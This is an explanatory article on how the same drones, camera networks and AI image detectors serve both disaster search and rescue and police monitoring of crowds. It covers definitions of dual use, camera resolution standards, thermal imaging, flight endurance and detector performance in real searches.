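# Dual-use surveillance technology: why the same drones, cameras and AI can serve disaster relief or mass monitoring

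## What dual use means and which technologies are at issue

Dual-use surveillance technology is equipment and software for watching people and places that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends or, in a narrower sense, both civil and military ones. The main examples today are drones, networks of fixed cameras, and artificial intelligence that sorts their images. Fire crews and mountain rescuers use them to find people who need help. Police forces, border agencies and armies use much the same equipment to monitor people, sometimes very many at once.

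The Skydio X10, a small American-made drone, is used for both rescue and monitoring. It carries a 48-megapixel zoom camera and a thermal camera, which detects heat and so works in the dark (DroneXL, 2026). On January 4, 2025, Las Vegas police flew X10s to a mountain where a 17-year-old hiker was stuck on a ledge. According to DroneXL (2025) and the manufacturer's *Lost hiker is found on a mountain ledge by LVMPD DFR unit*, the drones located the boy and lit the ledge for four hours while ground teams rescued him.

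On March 28, 2026, the Los Angeles police flew the same model over a "No Kings" rally against the Trump administration. City flight data list 32 launches over the area between 2 p.m. and 9 p.m., according to The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026). Nine of the flights began before police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5:30. The drones were part of a "drone as first responder" programme, in which police or firefighters send a remotely flown drone to emergency calls, often ahead of officers. In *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results*, Skydio credits two of its drones in the programme with helping to find a missing five-year-old in under five minutes.

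Sometimes only minutes separate the two uses. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Detail 2026 Report* (2026), a flight log for one specialist unit, lists two deployments on the night of June 18. The unit began a search for two missing mountain bikers at 10 p.m., and at 10:15 it had a drone over a crowd in Los Angeles after a World Cup match. The same lieutenant authorised both, and the results are recorded as "Persons located" and "Crowds dispersed". High-risk tactical operations, most of them to arrest a suspect, are more typical of the unit's work. They made up 44 of its 73 deployments up to June 24, while 15 were search and rescue and two were "looter suppression".

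### The senses of "dual use"

In export control, "dual use" refers to having both civil and military uses. Wernick (2023), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, quotes the European Union's export regulation as applying to items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, which in the 1990s wanted to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses. Controls on such goods are older. Scheffran (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses*, describes how, from the 1980s, controls that had divided East from West turned towards the global South, with separate supplier lists for nuclear, chemical and missile technology. The Gulf and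 Iraq wars and the attacks of September 11, 2001 then increased the number of technologies considered suspect.

Biologists and their regulators used the term differently, to contrast benefit with harm. After the anthrax letters of 2001, governments worried that someone could turn openly published medical research on pathogens into a weapon. That person might be a lone worker with access to a laboratory, so the distinction between civil and military use was little help. In 2010 the World Health Organization issued guidance on well-intended research that others might easily misapply. The US government adopted an oversight policy for "dual use research of concern" in 2012 and issued a replacement in 2024.

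This second meaning has spread to AI policy. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), a paper on the safety of language models, cites the 2012 life-science policy. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) applies the idea to simulations in which AI agents stand in for citizens. Officials can use these simulations to test a policy in advance, but a manipulator can also use them to refine methods of social control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) does not apply this meaning consistently. It defines dual-use science by benefit and harm, but its examples are discoveries that governments repurposed for military applications, and it mentions only the military uses of drones.

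A still wider usage no longer treats dual use as a property of the item alone. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) calls dual use "relational" because it depends on the organisation and the problem as well as on what the device can do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in emergencies, goes further, defining dual use as the movement of capabilities, including datasets, staff routines and concepts, between humanitarian, police, border and military settings. Its example is "vulnerability assessment", which has different meanings when applied to flood victims, migrants at a border and enemy targets. This definition suits surveillance systems, since organisations often pass on a database or a way of working. But it also makes almost anything qualify as dual use, so the label alone no longer separates a dangerous system from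 a harmless one.

Flights by the same type of drone can be grouped differently under the first two senses of dual use. Skydio supplies the US Army as well as police forces, so an export official may well treat its drones as dual-use items. Under the civil-and-military sense, the Las Vegas hiker rescue and the Los Angeles protest flights belong together because both are civil, while an army unit's flight to find its own wounded would be military. Under the beneficial-and-harmful sense, the two rescues belong together and the protest flights are the disputed case. Export law needs the civil-and-military sense, but the beneficial-and-harmful sense is the useful one for choosing between relief and monitoring.

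### Targeted search and mass monitoring

Surveillance is the systematic observation of a person, a population or a place to gather information or to influence, manage or direct people. By that definition the search for the hiker was surveillance, and few people would object to it. The objections concern mass monitoring, which is the systematic observation of a population without suspicion of, or concern for, any particular person in it. Targeted search means looking for a particular person or thing, in a limited place and for a limited time. Mass monitoring and targeted search differ on four variables.

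| | Targeted search | Mass monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the operator watches | One person or thing, and whoever happens to be nearby | Everyone who lives in or passes through the area |
| For how long | Until the search succeeds or the crew gives up | Continuously or repeatedly, with no natural end |
| What the operator keeps | Little or nothing after the case closes | Records of everyone, in case they prove useful |
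| Who may act on it | The team that asked for the search | Any agency with access, for purposes it may choose later |

In November 2025, a drone helped rescue a lost hiker in Lake County, California. *Sheriff's new drone technology helps Search and Rescue find lost hiker* (Larson, 2025) reports that the hiker had been in the wilderness for about nine hours and was tired and unable to get out, and that deputies could not tell which path the hiker had taken. A drone operator launched from the last known location, soon spotted the hiker, and guided a deputy and her dog there, after which there was no further reason to watch.

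Police drone use can be just as narrow. According to the Union County Sheriff's Office's *2026 Drone Deployment* (2026), the Oregon county's drone watched over a tactical team serving a search warrant on May 1, 2026. Three days later, its thermal camera helped searchers rule out areas of dense woodland while they looked for a lost mushroom picker. Both the law enforcement flight and the rescue flight had a defined purpose and an end.

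The Los Angeles protest flights are hard to classify as either search or monitoring. An LAPD lieutenant, Matthew Jacobs, told The Intercept that the department was looking for specific people and does not record "unless there is a crime occurring", which would make the flights a kind of search. But Jacobs also said that at times the department just wants to see how big a crowd is, and he would not explain why drones were up hours before the dispersal order. The operation was closer to monitoring in whom the police watched and for how long, though it covered one crowd on one day rather than a whole population. What the police kept is harder to judge, because they store any recorded footage indefinitely but did not answer when asked how much protest data they had.

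Retention, the time an operator keeps a record before deleting it, varies a good deal between agencies. Texas state police flew 16 drone missions related to the No Kings protests of October 18, 2025. *Texas DPS Drone Missions over Protests Focused on Public Safety, Not Surveillance* (Magill, 2025) reports that the agency said it would keep images for one year and would not use them to identify or investigate individuals. One of the flights also helped locate a person with heat stroke, so a single flight over a crowd can serve both monitoring and emergency aid.

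The Texas statement is a promise about future conduct, and stored images remain after the event for which an agency took them. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Magill that police could run any such footage through facial recognition, though she acknowledged that it is not yet clear how they use it. In Los Angeles, LAist reported, speakers at a public meeting feared the drones could help identify people vulnerable to federal immigration enforcement. Their fear concerns who may act on what the cameras record, which is the last row of the table.

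### Drones, camera networks and AI classification

Police watched crowds from the air before small drones existed. *Curbs Needed On Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (ACLU, 2024) cites FBI aircraft flown over the protests in Ferguson and Baltimore. Small drones have made this surveillance cheaper and automated more of the flying. "Autonomous" can refer to several abilities, the simplest of which is taking off from a dock. *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* (Ludwig, 2026) includes a photograph of a Skydio X10 leaving a rooftop station in Huntington Beach, California. The second ability is avoiding obstacles, for which the X10 has six navigation cameras. The third is following a moving target. Skydio's chief executive has demonstrated how two officers could run eight drones while the software tracks licence plates and trails people of interest.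 In the most advanced form, software chooses where to fly next based on what the cameras have already seen. A drone with only the first two abilities can leave every decision about where to look to a person.

In the United States, an agency needs a federal waiver to run such drone flights on a large scale. Over 1,000 public safety agencies had one by February 2026, according to an article by Lipton filed under *police drones* on Techdirt. Many of those agencies have yet to start a programme, though.

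Fixed camera networks may watch forests for smoke or streets for traffic. Their most contested form is the licence-plate reader, a roadside camera that records passing vehicles and makes the records searchable. *Cops' eyes in the skies* (Mullen, 2026) reports that these readers collect every plate that passes them, and that rogue officers have used data from one large supplier, Flock, to stalk former wives. Police can also load a hotlist of plates, which triggers an alert when a camera sees one of them. Someone has to send a drone, usually after something has happened, but a network has already recorded the street, so an officer can look up where a car was last Tuesday, whether to trace an abducted child's kidnapper or to stalk a former wife.

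AI classification software assigns an image, or part of one, to a category such as person, vehicle, smoke or collapsed roof. It is attractive because people are poor at looking through long runs of pictures. In one missing-person search, reviewers went through 1,500 drone images and missed the victim, who was in several of them behind evergreen brush. That failure led to LOC8, a program that scans every pixel for a colour the user chooses, such as that of the missing person's jacket. DroneXL's *LOC8 Plus Skydio Run Coconino's AI Search Engine* (2026) describes how the sheriff's office in Coconino County, Arizona, now uses LOC8 and is working with a Scottish company on models fitted to the local terrain. The label "AI" thus covers everything from a colour-matching rule to a network that has learned from thousands of examples. Learned models also allow a kind of surveillance that the colour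 rule does not. Wernick notes that surveillance no longer needs to start from a specific individual, because software can scan a population and sort it into groups by shared characteristics.

### From sensing to action

Any of these systems, whatever its purpose, works through some or all of five stages:

1. Sensing: a camera turns light or heat into an image.
2. Detection: a person or a program decides that a person, vehicle, fire or damaged building is present in the image.
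3. Identification: a person or a program decides which person or vehicle it is, by matching against a record.
4. Storage and linking: the operator keeps the result and joins it to other records.
5. Action: someone sends a rescue team, stops a car or makes an arrest.

Rescuers can often act as soon as they detect someone. On April 26, 2026, the Los Angeles sheriff's drone unit failed to find a missing person in Calabasas but found another hiker in distress, whom rescuers brought to safety without first needing to know who the hiker was. Monitoring that aims to follow people over time needs steps between detection and action, because a record of a stranger is of little use until somebody can link it to a name, a license plate or an earlier sighting.

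The same sensor may be able to detect people at one range and identify them at another. Skydio advertises that its X10 drone can detect a person from more than 8,000 feet, identify an individual from more than 2,500 feet and read a license plate from 800 feet. "Identify" here may mean only that a viewer could make out the person's features. Naming the person requires a record to match against, which comes from a source other than the drone.

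### How to measure a detector

Recall is the share of real targets that a detection or identification system finds. A false alarm is a report of a target that is not there, or a match to the wrong person. Most systems give each candidate a score and report those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also produces more false alarms. The base rate is the share of the people or scenes examined that are what the operator is looking for.

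LOC8 flags a photograph if even a single pixel matches the chosen colour. Even so, Deputy Paul Clifton, who leads the Coconino programme, said it may cut the number of pictures a searcher must look at from a thousand to twenty. That figure measures labour saved. Measuring recall would require counting the searches in which the software failed to detect a missing person who was in the photographs.

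The share of alerts that are correct depends partly on the base rate, or how common the target is, as two invented examples show. Suppose the lost person appears in 5 of 1,000 photographs, and the software flags 20, of which 4 are right. Its recall is 80 per cent and one alert in five is correct. A reviewer can clear the 16 false alarms in minutes. Now suppose a face-matching system scans a crowd of 50,000 that contains 5 wanted people. If it finds all five and wrongly matches only one in a thousand of the rest, it makes about 50 false matches, and about one alert in eleven is correct.

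If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of non-targets that the system wrongly reports, the share of alerts that are correct is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The face matcher in the example has perfect recall and raises false alarms at about one-sixteenth the rate of the photograph search. Its alerts are still less likely to be correct, because wanted people are fifty times rarer in the crowd than the lost person is in the photographs.

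## What a drone can see from the air

Software can find or identify a person only if the camera has recorded enough detail. That detail depends on the drone's height, the lens's angle of view and the number of pixels in the frame. With a given camera, flying lower or narrowing the angle of view records more detail but covers less ground in each frame.

### Height, lens and pixels

Engineers measure detail in pixels per metre, the number of pixels that span one metre of the scene. Suppose a camera points straight down from height *h*, and its field of view, the angle from the left edge of the frame to the right, is θ. The ground from the spot below the drone to the edge of the frame then measures *h* × tan(θ/2). The whole frame is twice as wide, so for an image *W* pixels across:

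pixels per metre = *W* / (2 × *h* × tan(θ/2))

A 4K video frame is 3,840 pixels wide. From 117 metres up, just under the height limit for most small drones in the United States and Europe, a camera with a 70-degree view captures 164 metres of ground across the frame, at about 23 pixels per metre. A person's shoulders, half a metre across, take up about 12 pixels. The resolution rises to 91 pixels per metre at a height of 30 metres and 274 at 10 metres.

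The number of pixels needed depends on the task. The usual standard for security cameras is IEC 62676-4, the International Electrotechnical Commission's guidelines for video surveillance, which classify images by pixel density. Under the 2014 edition, 25 pixels per metre was enough to detect a person and 250 to identify one. The second edition, published in October 2025, has a new scale of seven densities from 20 to 1,500 pixels per metre, according to the foreword to IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025). *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), by the camera maker Axis, describes what a viewer can do at each density.

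| Height | Pixels per metre | Class, 2014 edition | Class, 2025 edition | What a viewer can tell (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 m | 23 | Just short of Detect (25) | Overview (20) | Whether an object is moving |
| 30 m | 91 | Observe (62.5) | Discern (80) | Whether it is a person, a vehicle or an animal |
| 10 m | 274 | Identify (250) | Characterize (250) | What type of person it is, and how they walk and behave |

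A density of 250 pixels per metre therefore no longer counts as identification. Verifying a known person now takes 500, the Validate class, and establishing someone's identity with high certainty takes 1,500, the Scrutinize class. Michael Meissner, who led the revision, explains in Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* (2025) that the old figure came from analogue television, on the assumption that a viewer could clearly identify a person who filled the height of the screen. Forensic specialists objected to the 2014 wording because no video can identify anyone "beyond reasonable doubt". The top class now matches the quality of a passport photograph, and Meissner considers 500 pixels per metre sufficient for most face recognition software.

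The classes describe what a human viewer can make out in ordinary video, and Axis warns that software and thermal cameras need other definitions. Light, motion blur and compression also matter. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) flew a 4K camera at 117 metres and below and found that contrast matters too. Their software often detected a walker in red on bright gravel but rarely a motionless person in earth-coloured clothes.

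### Zoom and viewing angle

A drone can capture more detail by zooming in, without descending. For the drone at 117 metres, a zoom of about 11 times raises the resolution from 23 pixels per metre to 250, which on the 2014 scale is the difference between detecting a person and identifying one. On the 2025 scale, the same zoom reaches only Characterize. Reaching Validate would take a zoom of about 21 times, and reaching Scrutinize about 64 times.

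Few small drones have that much real magnification. Optical zoom adds detail, while digital zoom mostly enlarges pixels the sensor has already recorded. The Matrice 4T, a thermal-equipped model from the Chinese manufacturer DJI, has a wide lens equivalent to 24 millimetres on a full-frame camera and a telephoto equivalent to 168, seven times as long. DJI advertises a "112x hybrid zoom", but the remaining factor of 16 is digital. Through the telephoto, a 4K frame from 117 metres has about 160 pixels per metre, and the drone would have to descend to about 75 metres to reach 250. A still photograph at the camera's full 8,192 pixels would reach about 340 from the original height.

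Skydio claims that its X10 can identify individuals from more than 2,500 feet (about 760 metres), which is hard to take literally on either scale. At 250 pixels per metre, a 4K frame would be only 15 metres wide, and capturing that width from 760 metres would require a field of view of little more than one degree.

The operator may also see less than the camera records. DJI lists live video from its docked drones at 1080p or lower when viewed through its remote-control software. A 1080p frame is half as many pixels wide as a 4K frame, so the wide view from 117 metres arrives at about 12 pixels per metre. A search team reviewing footage overnight, or an investigator going back over a crowd, can therefore find people in the full-resolution recording whom nobody noticed during the flight.

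Operators use a wide view to decide where to look and a narrow one to examine what they find. *Online Planning for Sparse Ground Target Search from a High-Altitude UAV* (2026) tested this in simulation, using a low-resolution camera to search for a helipad. At 100 metres, fixed views did at least as well as software that chose where to point and zoom the camera. At 350 metres, only the zooming software succeeded reliably. The routine is the same for finding a hiker as for singling out one person at a rally.

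Zoom helps little if the face is out of view. A camera directly overhead records hair or a hat, the shoulders and perhaps the feet. People are also harder to detect from this angle. Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning*, tested detection from 15 to 30 metres up and reported that it weakened when the camera pointed straight down, because too few features were visible.

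To photograph a face, the operator has to tilt the camera, which puts the person farther away. If a camera 117 metres up looks 30 degrees below the horizon, the line of sight is 234 metres long and the pixel density halves, so reaching 250 pixels per metre takes 21x zoom instead of 11x. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, add that turbulent air blurs images at long range.

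### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off. According to *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026), people often stand out strongly against natural backgrounds, especially in darkness or shadow. The thermal camera on the Matrice 4T can detect temperature differences of about a twentieth of a degree.

The thermal camera's resolution is low, at 640 by 512 pixels. From 117 metres up, the frame is about 76 metres wide, which gives between eight and nine pixels per metre. A person lying on the ground appears as a warm streak about 14 pixels long, which is enough for a rescuer to act on. To reach 250 pixels per metre with the same camera, the drone would have to hover four metres above the ground.

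Thermal cameras fail when a person and the surroundings are close in temperature, as on rock that has been in the sun all day. Leaves, water and window glass also block the radiation, so the cameras cannot show a person under a flooded roof or below the surface. The best figures on these limits come from studies of animals. *Drone-Based Thermal Imaging in the Detection of Wildlife Carcasses and Disease Management*, a study of dead wild boar, found that detection in forests was more likely where more than 30 per cent of the canopy was open, and under cloud or at dawn. A carcass also had to be more than about 6.4°C warmer than the air. *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* describes searches of Czech fields before mowing. Crews found up to 100 per cent of the fawns in a field, and the best conditions were a height of about 40 metres and the early morning. These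 thresholds do not apply directly to people, because a living adult is larger than a fawn and warmer than most carcasses.

Drones can find people under trees by combining thermal images from many points along a flight path, which blurs the branches but keeps a warm body beneath them sharp. Venkat and Anjali describe a 2021 test by other researchers in which a drone found 38 of 42 people hidden this way. The drone flew at about 35 metres and one metre per second, and the people had to keep still. Eight flights covered about six hectares.

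Thermal images rarely reveal who somebody is, partly because their resolution is low. They are also hard to match to passport and police photographs, which record reflected light, whereas a thermal camera records emitted heat. *VTF900* (2026), which introduces paired visible and thermal face images from 900 people, calls this mismatch fundamental. *Multi-Domain Biometric Recognition using Body Embeddings* (2025) points out that a person's heat pattern also shifts with exercise and surroundings, while visible appearance stays fairly stable. Datasets like *VTF900* are meant to make matching easier, so thermal images may not keep protecting people's identities.

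A drone that carried only a thermal camera would thus suit search better than monitoring, but most rescue models carry other equipment too. Alongside its thermal camera, the Matrice 4T has a telephoto camera and a near-infrared lamp whose narrow beam can light a distant subject for the non-thermal cameras at night. The operator can find a warm shape and then switch lenses to see who it is, whether to confirm a rescue find or to identify someone for the police.

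### Area covered and time on station

A drone flying back and forth covers ground at a rate of its strip width multiplied by its speed. At 10 metres per second, with neighbouring strips overlapping by a fifth, the 4K camera can search one square kilometre from 117 metres in eight passes and about 15 minutes. From 30 metres it needs 30 passes and 52 minutes, and from 10 metres 90 passes and two and a half hours. Thermal coverage from 40 metres would take about 83 minutes. The technique for seeing through leaves is far slower. At six hectares per eight flights, it would need more than 130 flights to cover the same square.

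Zooming in from a greater height does not speed up such a search, because at 250 pixels per metre a 4K frame is 15 metres wide at any height. Covering the whole square at that density takes more than two hours, so few crews would try. In *Drone search techniques in SAR operations*, the Norwegian police recommend climbing to a high point and turning the drone in place for a quick scan with the thermal and video cameras before starting a structured pattern. This scan may find anyone in the open within minutes.

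A sweep also shows each place only briefly, for about nine seconds on the pass from 117 metres. That is usually enough to count damaged houses but reveals very little about anyone's habits. Watching for longer means hovering or returning, so endurance matters more for monitoring than for a survey.

An ordinary battery drone stays up for less than an hour. DJI lists the Matrice 4T's flight time as 49 minutes, or 42 minutes when hovering, measured in still air until the battery is empty. Recharging takes about 78 minutes, so a crew with one battery could watch for about a third of the time at best. Spare batteries avoid the wait, but someone has to be on site to change them.

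Docked drones remove the need for that person. DJI's Dock 3, a 55-kilogram box, shelters a drone, launches it and recharges it from 15 to 95 per cent in 27 minutes. That charge would support about 38 minutes of hovering, so two docks close together could keep one drone overhead around the clock in good weather. At the advertised maximum radius of 10 kilometres, the drone can hover for 18 minutes per flight, according to DJI. Permanent cover at that distance would take about four drones, counting travel and charging.

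The dock is less dependable after a disaster. It needs mains power and a network connection. Its backup battery lasts for more than four hours, but DJI states that this battery does not charge the aircraft. If a storm brings down the local grid, the docked drone has one flight left, while a crew with a van and a generator can keep flying. Docks suit places where the operator expects to fly often and the infrastructure is intact, so they fit a police district better than a flood zone.

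A tethered drone draws its power through a cable from the ground and can stay up for many hours. The cable fixes its position and limits its height, so it cannot search a hillside, but it can watch a camp, a border crossing or a public square, or serve as a temporary radio mast for rescuers. From 60 metres up, a telephoto camera like DJI's would capture about 37 pixels per metre in a 4K frame at a point half a kilometre away. That is just short of the 40 pixels per metre required for the 2025 standard's Outline class, at which a viewer can tell which way something is moving.

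Larger aircraft can watch a whole district at once. Nguyen and colleagues describe the Supervolo, a petrol-driven aircraft that flies for eight hours at 400 metres and captures a square kilometre at a time, at 20 centimetres per pixel. Their most extreme example is Gorgon Stare, a Pentagon system from 2011. A large military drone carried it at 7,000 metres over Iraq and Afghanistan, with 368 cameras that together recorded 1.8 billion pixels per frame. Nguyen and colleagues say it watched a 10-by-10-kilometre city continuously at 15 centimetres per pixel, but 1.8 billion pixels spread over 100 square kilometres would give about 24 centimetres per pixel. Solar-powered aircraft in the stratosphere can stay up for weeks, but at about 20 kilometres they need much longer lenses for the same detail.

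At 15 to 24 centimetres per pixel, a person is a dot two or three pixels across, far below even the Overview class. Nguyen and colleagues still judge the images sufficient to monitor any person or vehicle in the city. An analyst can follow a dot from frame to frame, and a dot that leaves the same house every morning probably belongs to someone who lives there. A system that stays overhead long enough can therefore monitor a population with less detail than a rescuer needs to tell a person from a deer. Baltimore's police tried a wide-area camera of this kind in 2020.

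The table compares the needs of three tasks. Its pixel figures are rough estimates from the formula and the 2025 classes.

| Task | Detail | Duration | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a missing person | About 20 pixels per metre to notice a possible person, 80 or more to confirm one; thermal at night | Minutes to hours | Further passes over the same ground, from another angle or at dawn |
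| Damage survey | 5 to 25 pixels per metre for lost roofs and blocked roads; 250 or more for cracks a few millimetres wide | Seconds over each building | Once, and again after a new flood or aftershock |
| Monitoring of a district | About 5 pixels per metre to follow movement; 500 or more, at chosen points, to recognise faces or read licence plates | Continuous, or long enough to show people's routines | Daily |

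## How AI finds people and damage in disaster imagery

A pilot watching one screen can easily miss a person 117 metres below, and a long search produces more photographs than a team can examine carefully. Detection software picks out a few places in the images that are worth a closer look. Related software classifies buildings as damaged or intact after a storm or earthquake.

### From the camera to the ground team

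On the evening of June 23, 2026, two hikers failed to return from a walking track in Australia's Snowy Mountains. Fire and Rescue NSW (2026), the New South Wales fire service, reports that its crew flew a drone over the area in a grid. The drone's software detected the pair in the bush, and the thermal camera zoomed in to confirm the find. The operator then used the drone's spotlight to direct the ground team. DroneXL (2026) reports that the men were about 500 metres off the track and that this was the service's first live find with the software.

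Most detectors accept an image of a fixed size, often 640 or 1,024 pixels on a side. Shrinking a whole 4K frame to 640 pixels could leave a distant person only two pixels wide. To avoid this, software often cuts the frame into overlapping tiles, searches each at full resolution and merges the results, a method called tiling. Venkat and Anjali tested it on film of a walker from 117 metres. A standard detector had the walker among its 16 highest-scoring detections in 2 per cent of frames when it searched the shrunken frame, and in 92 per cent when it searched 24 tiles. Tiling took 24 times as much computing, though, and it did badly on film from 9 metres up, where the walker was in the top 16 in only 4 per cent of frames.

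The detector draws boxes around possible people, and the pilot sees only those that score above a confidence threshold. Fire and Rescue NSW sets its threshold low. Inspector Phillip Eberle described an object that the software rates as 35 per cent likely to be human, and said the system would not pick it up if the crew required certainty. In a search, a false alarm means a short detour for the pilot, whereas a missed hiker may die. A low threshold is harder to justify when a false alarm can lead to an arrest.

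Eberle's pilots fly the drone to each possible sighting and check it themselves before anyone sets out on foot. The walk in took longest. The ground team needed about four hours to reach the two men, who got out around midnight with mild exposure. The men had also been waving a phone's red light at the drone, so, as DroneXL points out, the rescue doesn't show whether the software would have found someone unconscious. The service's account doesn't include the number of misses or false alarms.

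### Tests in smoke, rain and darkness

Rescuers often fly in bad weather or at night, but developers mostly test their detectors on clear daytime pictures. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) measured how much this difference matters for three detectors. Faster R-CNN proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, YOLOv11 does both in one pass, and RT-DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The test images came from HERIDAL, a collection of wilderness photographs taken from high up, and SARD, a set of frames from lower-altitude video of actors playing lost or injured people.

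Vinaykumar and Kamasani altered these images to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, at three strengths each. With the unaltered images, that makes 28 versions, and testing three detectors on two image collections gives 168 test conditions. For each detector and collection, they chose the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms on clear images. They then kept it fixed, because a search crew also commits to a threshold before takeoff.

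The table shows recall at the strongest level of some of these conditions, as a range over the three detectors.

| Condition | HERIDAL (high altitude) | SARD (lower altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Sun glare on water | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | 0–6% | 78–86% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

Simulated rain slightly reduced the detectors' performance on SARD and nearly eliminated it on HERIDAL. The difference may have nothing to do with altitude. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scaled the rain streaks to the size of the whole picture. HERIDAL's pictures are about six times as wide as SARD's, but the people in both take up a similar number of pixels, so the streaks on HERIDAL were much longer relative to a person. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not run the test that would separate these explanations, so a small loss in rain on one camera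 does not guarantee a small loss on another.

The strongest darkening left about a twentieth of the original light, which is a dim dusk rather than night, and no detector found anyone in either collection. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because a score that averages over all thresholds also fell almost to zero. Vinaykumar and Kamasani then ran YOLOv11 on 300 real night images from drones, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those images showed lit city scenes, unlike the staged rescues the detector had trained on, and there was no daytime comparison, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to darkness. Extra training on darkened pictures raised the share of people found at the strongest darkening to between 6 and 19 per cent, but the detector still found only 4 of the 759 people in the real night images. These tests used ordinary cameras, not thermal ones.

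This kind of failure is hard to notice. As conditions worsened, the detectors mostly stopped drawing boxes, while the boxes they still drew stayed on the person. An operator would notice a misplaced box, but a frame with no boxes looks the same whether the hillside is empty or the software failed to detect the people on it, so the crew may mark the area as searched and move on. Having a human check every alert removes false alarms but cannot recover a person who triggered no alert. Other failures are easy to notice, such as when sun glare on water raised one detector's false alarms on SARD from 33 to 655.

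People rarely recheck negative results. The 2025 paper *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* describes a model that labelled roads in drone images after two hurricanes in Florida in 2024. According to the paper, responders inspected reported damage immediately but largely ignored the labels for clear roads, so a blocked road mislabelled as clear would probably have gone unchecked. For search flights, Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest measuring light levels on board the aircraft and telling operators when the detector is outside the conditions in which it works.

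### Unfamiliar places and small computers

Small drones have weak computers and narrow radio links, and they usually fly over ground their developers have never photographed. Venkat and Anjali tested detection under those limits, using HERIDAL photographs from 15 mountain locations. They trained on some locations, set the threshold at another, and tested on the rest. In one run, they set a standard detector, YOLO11n, to give 0.5 false alarms per photograph. At the new locations, it found 45 per cent of people and gave 0.87 false alarms per photograph. Across their runs, false alarms at new locations were 1.7 to 3.4 times the target. This may happen because bare rock or scrub is rare where the crew sets the threshold but common at the next site.

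Published scores can hide this problem because frames shot seconds apart on one flight are nearly identical, so a detector may be tested on almost the same picture it trained on. In the copy of HERIDAL that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 published test images were exact duplicates of training images. In a separate, exploratory comparison on thermal images, a small detector's recall fell from 33 to 12 per cent when they tested it on recordings kept entirely out of training.

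They propose dividing the work between the drone and a computer on the ground. The drone picks the 16 most promising spots in each frame and sends only those small crops, about 154 kilobytes in total, to a larger model on the ground, which scores them again. With YOLO11n choosing the crops, this raised recall from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent, a gain with a 95 per cent interval of 2.4 to 12.5 percentage points. False alarms fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per photograph, but unevenly across locations, and the drop could be chance. Keeping only 16 crops also loses some people, since the person was in one of them 71 per cent of the time, against 81 per cent for all of the detector's candidates.

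The full system has not flown yet. Venkat and Anjali ran their own much smaller detector on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, but did not run YOLO11n on it. On thermal images, their detector found 10 per cent of people and YOLO11n found 55 per cent. On colour footage of a motionless person in earth tones, filmed from 60 metres or higher, each detector had the person in its top 16 results in at most 7.5 per cent of samples. When the same person wore a bright vest, YOLO11n had them in its top 16 in up to 100 per cent of samples from 90 metres.

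Drones have done better under trees by flying low and slowly. The 2021 test in which a drone found 38 of 42 hidden people used a technique called airborne optical sectioning. A small computer on the drone combined the thermal images, searched them for people and sent only the results to the ground. It gave one false alert on the flights along planned paths. Because the method is slow, Venkat and Anjali plan to use a fast pass with a colour camera to choose where to use it.

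### What happened in real searches

A detector that does well on a benchmark can fail in a real search, as happened in the case of Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker who went missing on a mountain trail in Nara, Japan, on April 10, 2023. The authorities stopped searching three days later, and her family hired private teams whose drones collected 98.9 gigabytes of images. The teams tried LOC8, the colour-matching program now used in Coconino County, without success. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) reports that a learned detector that had found 84 per cent of people on the HERIDAL benchmark missed members of the search team who were in the pictures, and marked rocks and tree limbs as people.

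*Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) reports that analysis of 18,759 frames produced no useful lead. Three different methods identified only four images with possible signs of a person. The detector also missed searchers who the analysts knew were there, which exposed failures that could otherwise have gone unnoticed. A crew could test for such failures by flying the drone over a colleague before trusting frames in which the detector finds no one.

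In 2025, software led searchers in Italy to the body of Nicola Ivaldo, a climber who had disappeared on Monviso ten months earlier, in September 2024. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, drones took 2,600 pictures of 183 hectares of the mountain's north face in five hours. Software searched the pictures in an afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels, which was Ivaldo's helmet. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that rain and fog delayed the team before a drone went back to check the spot. The whole operation took less than 72 hours. Because Ivaldo was already dead, the rescue in the Snowy Mountains is better evidence that such software can help find people alive.

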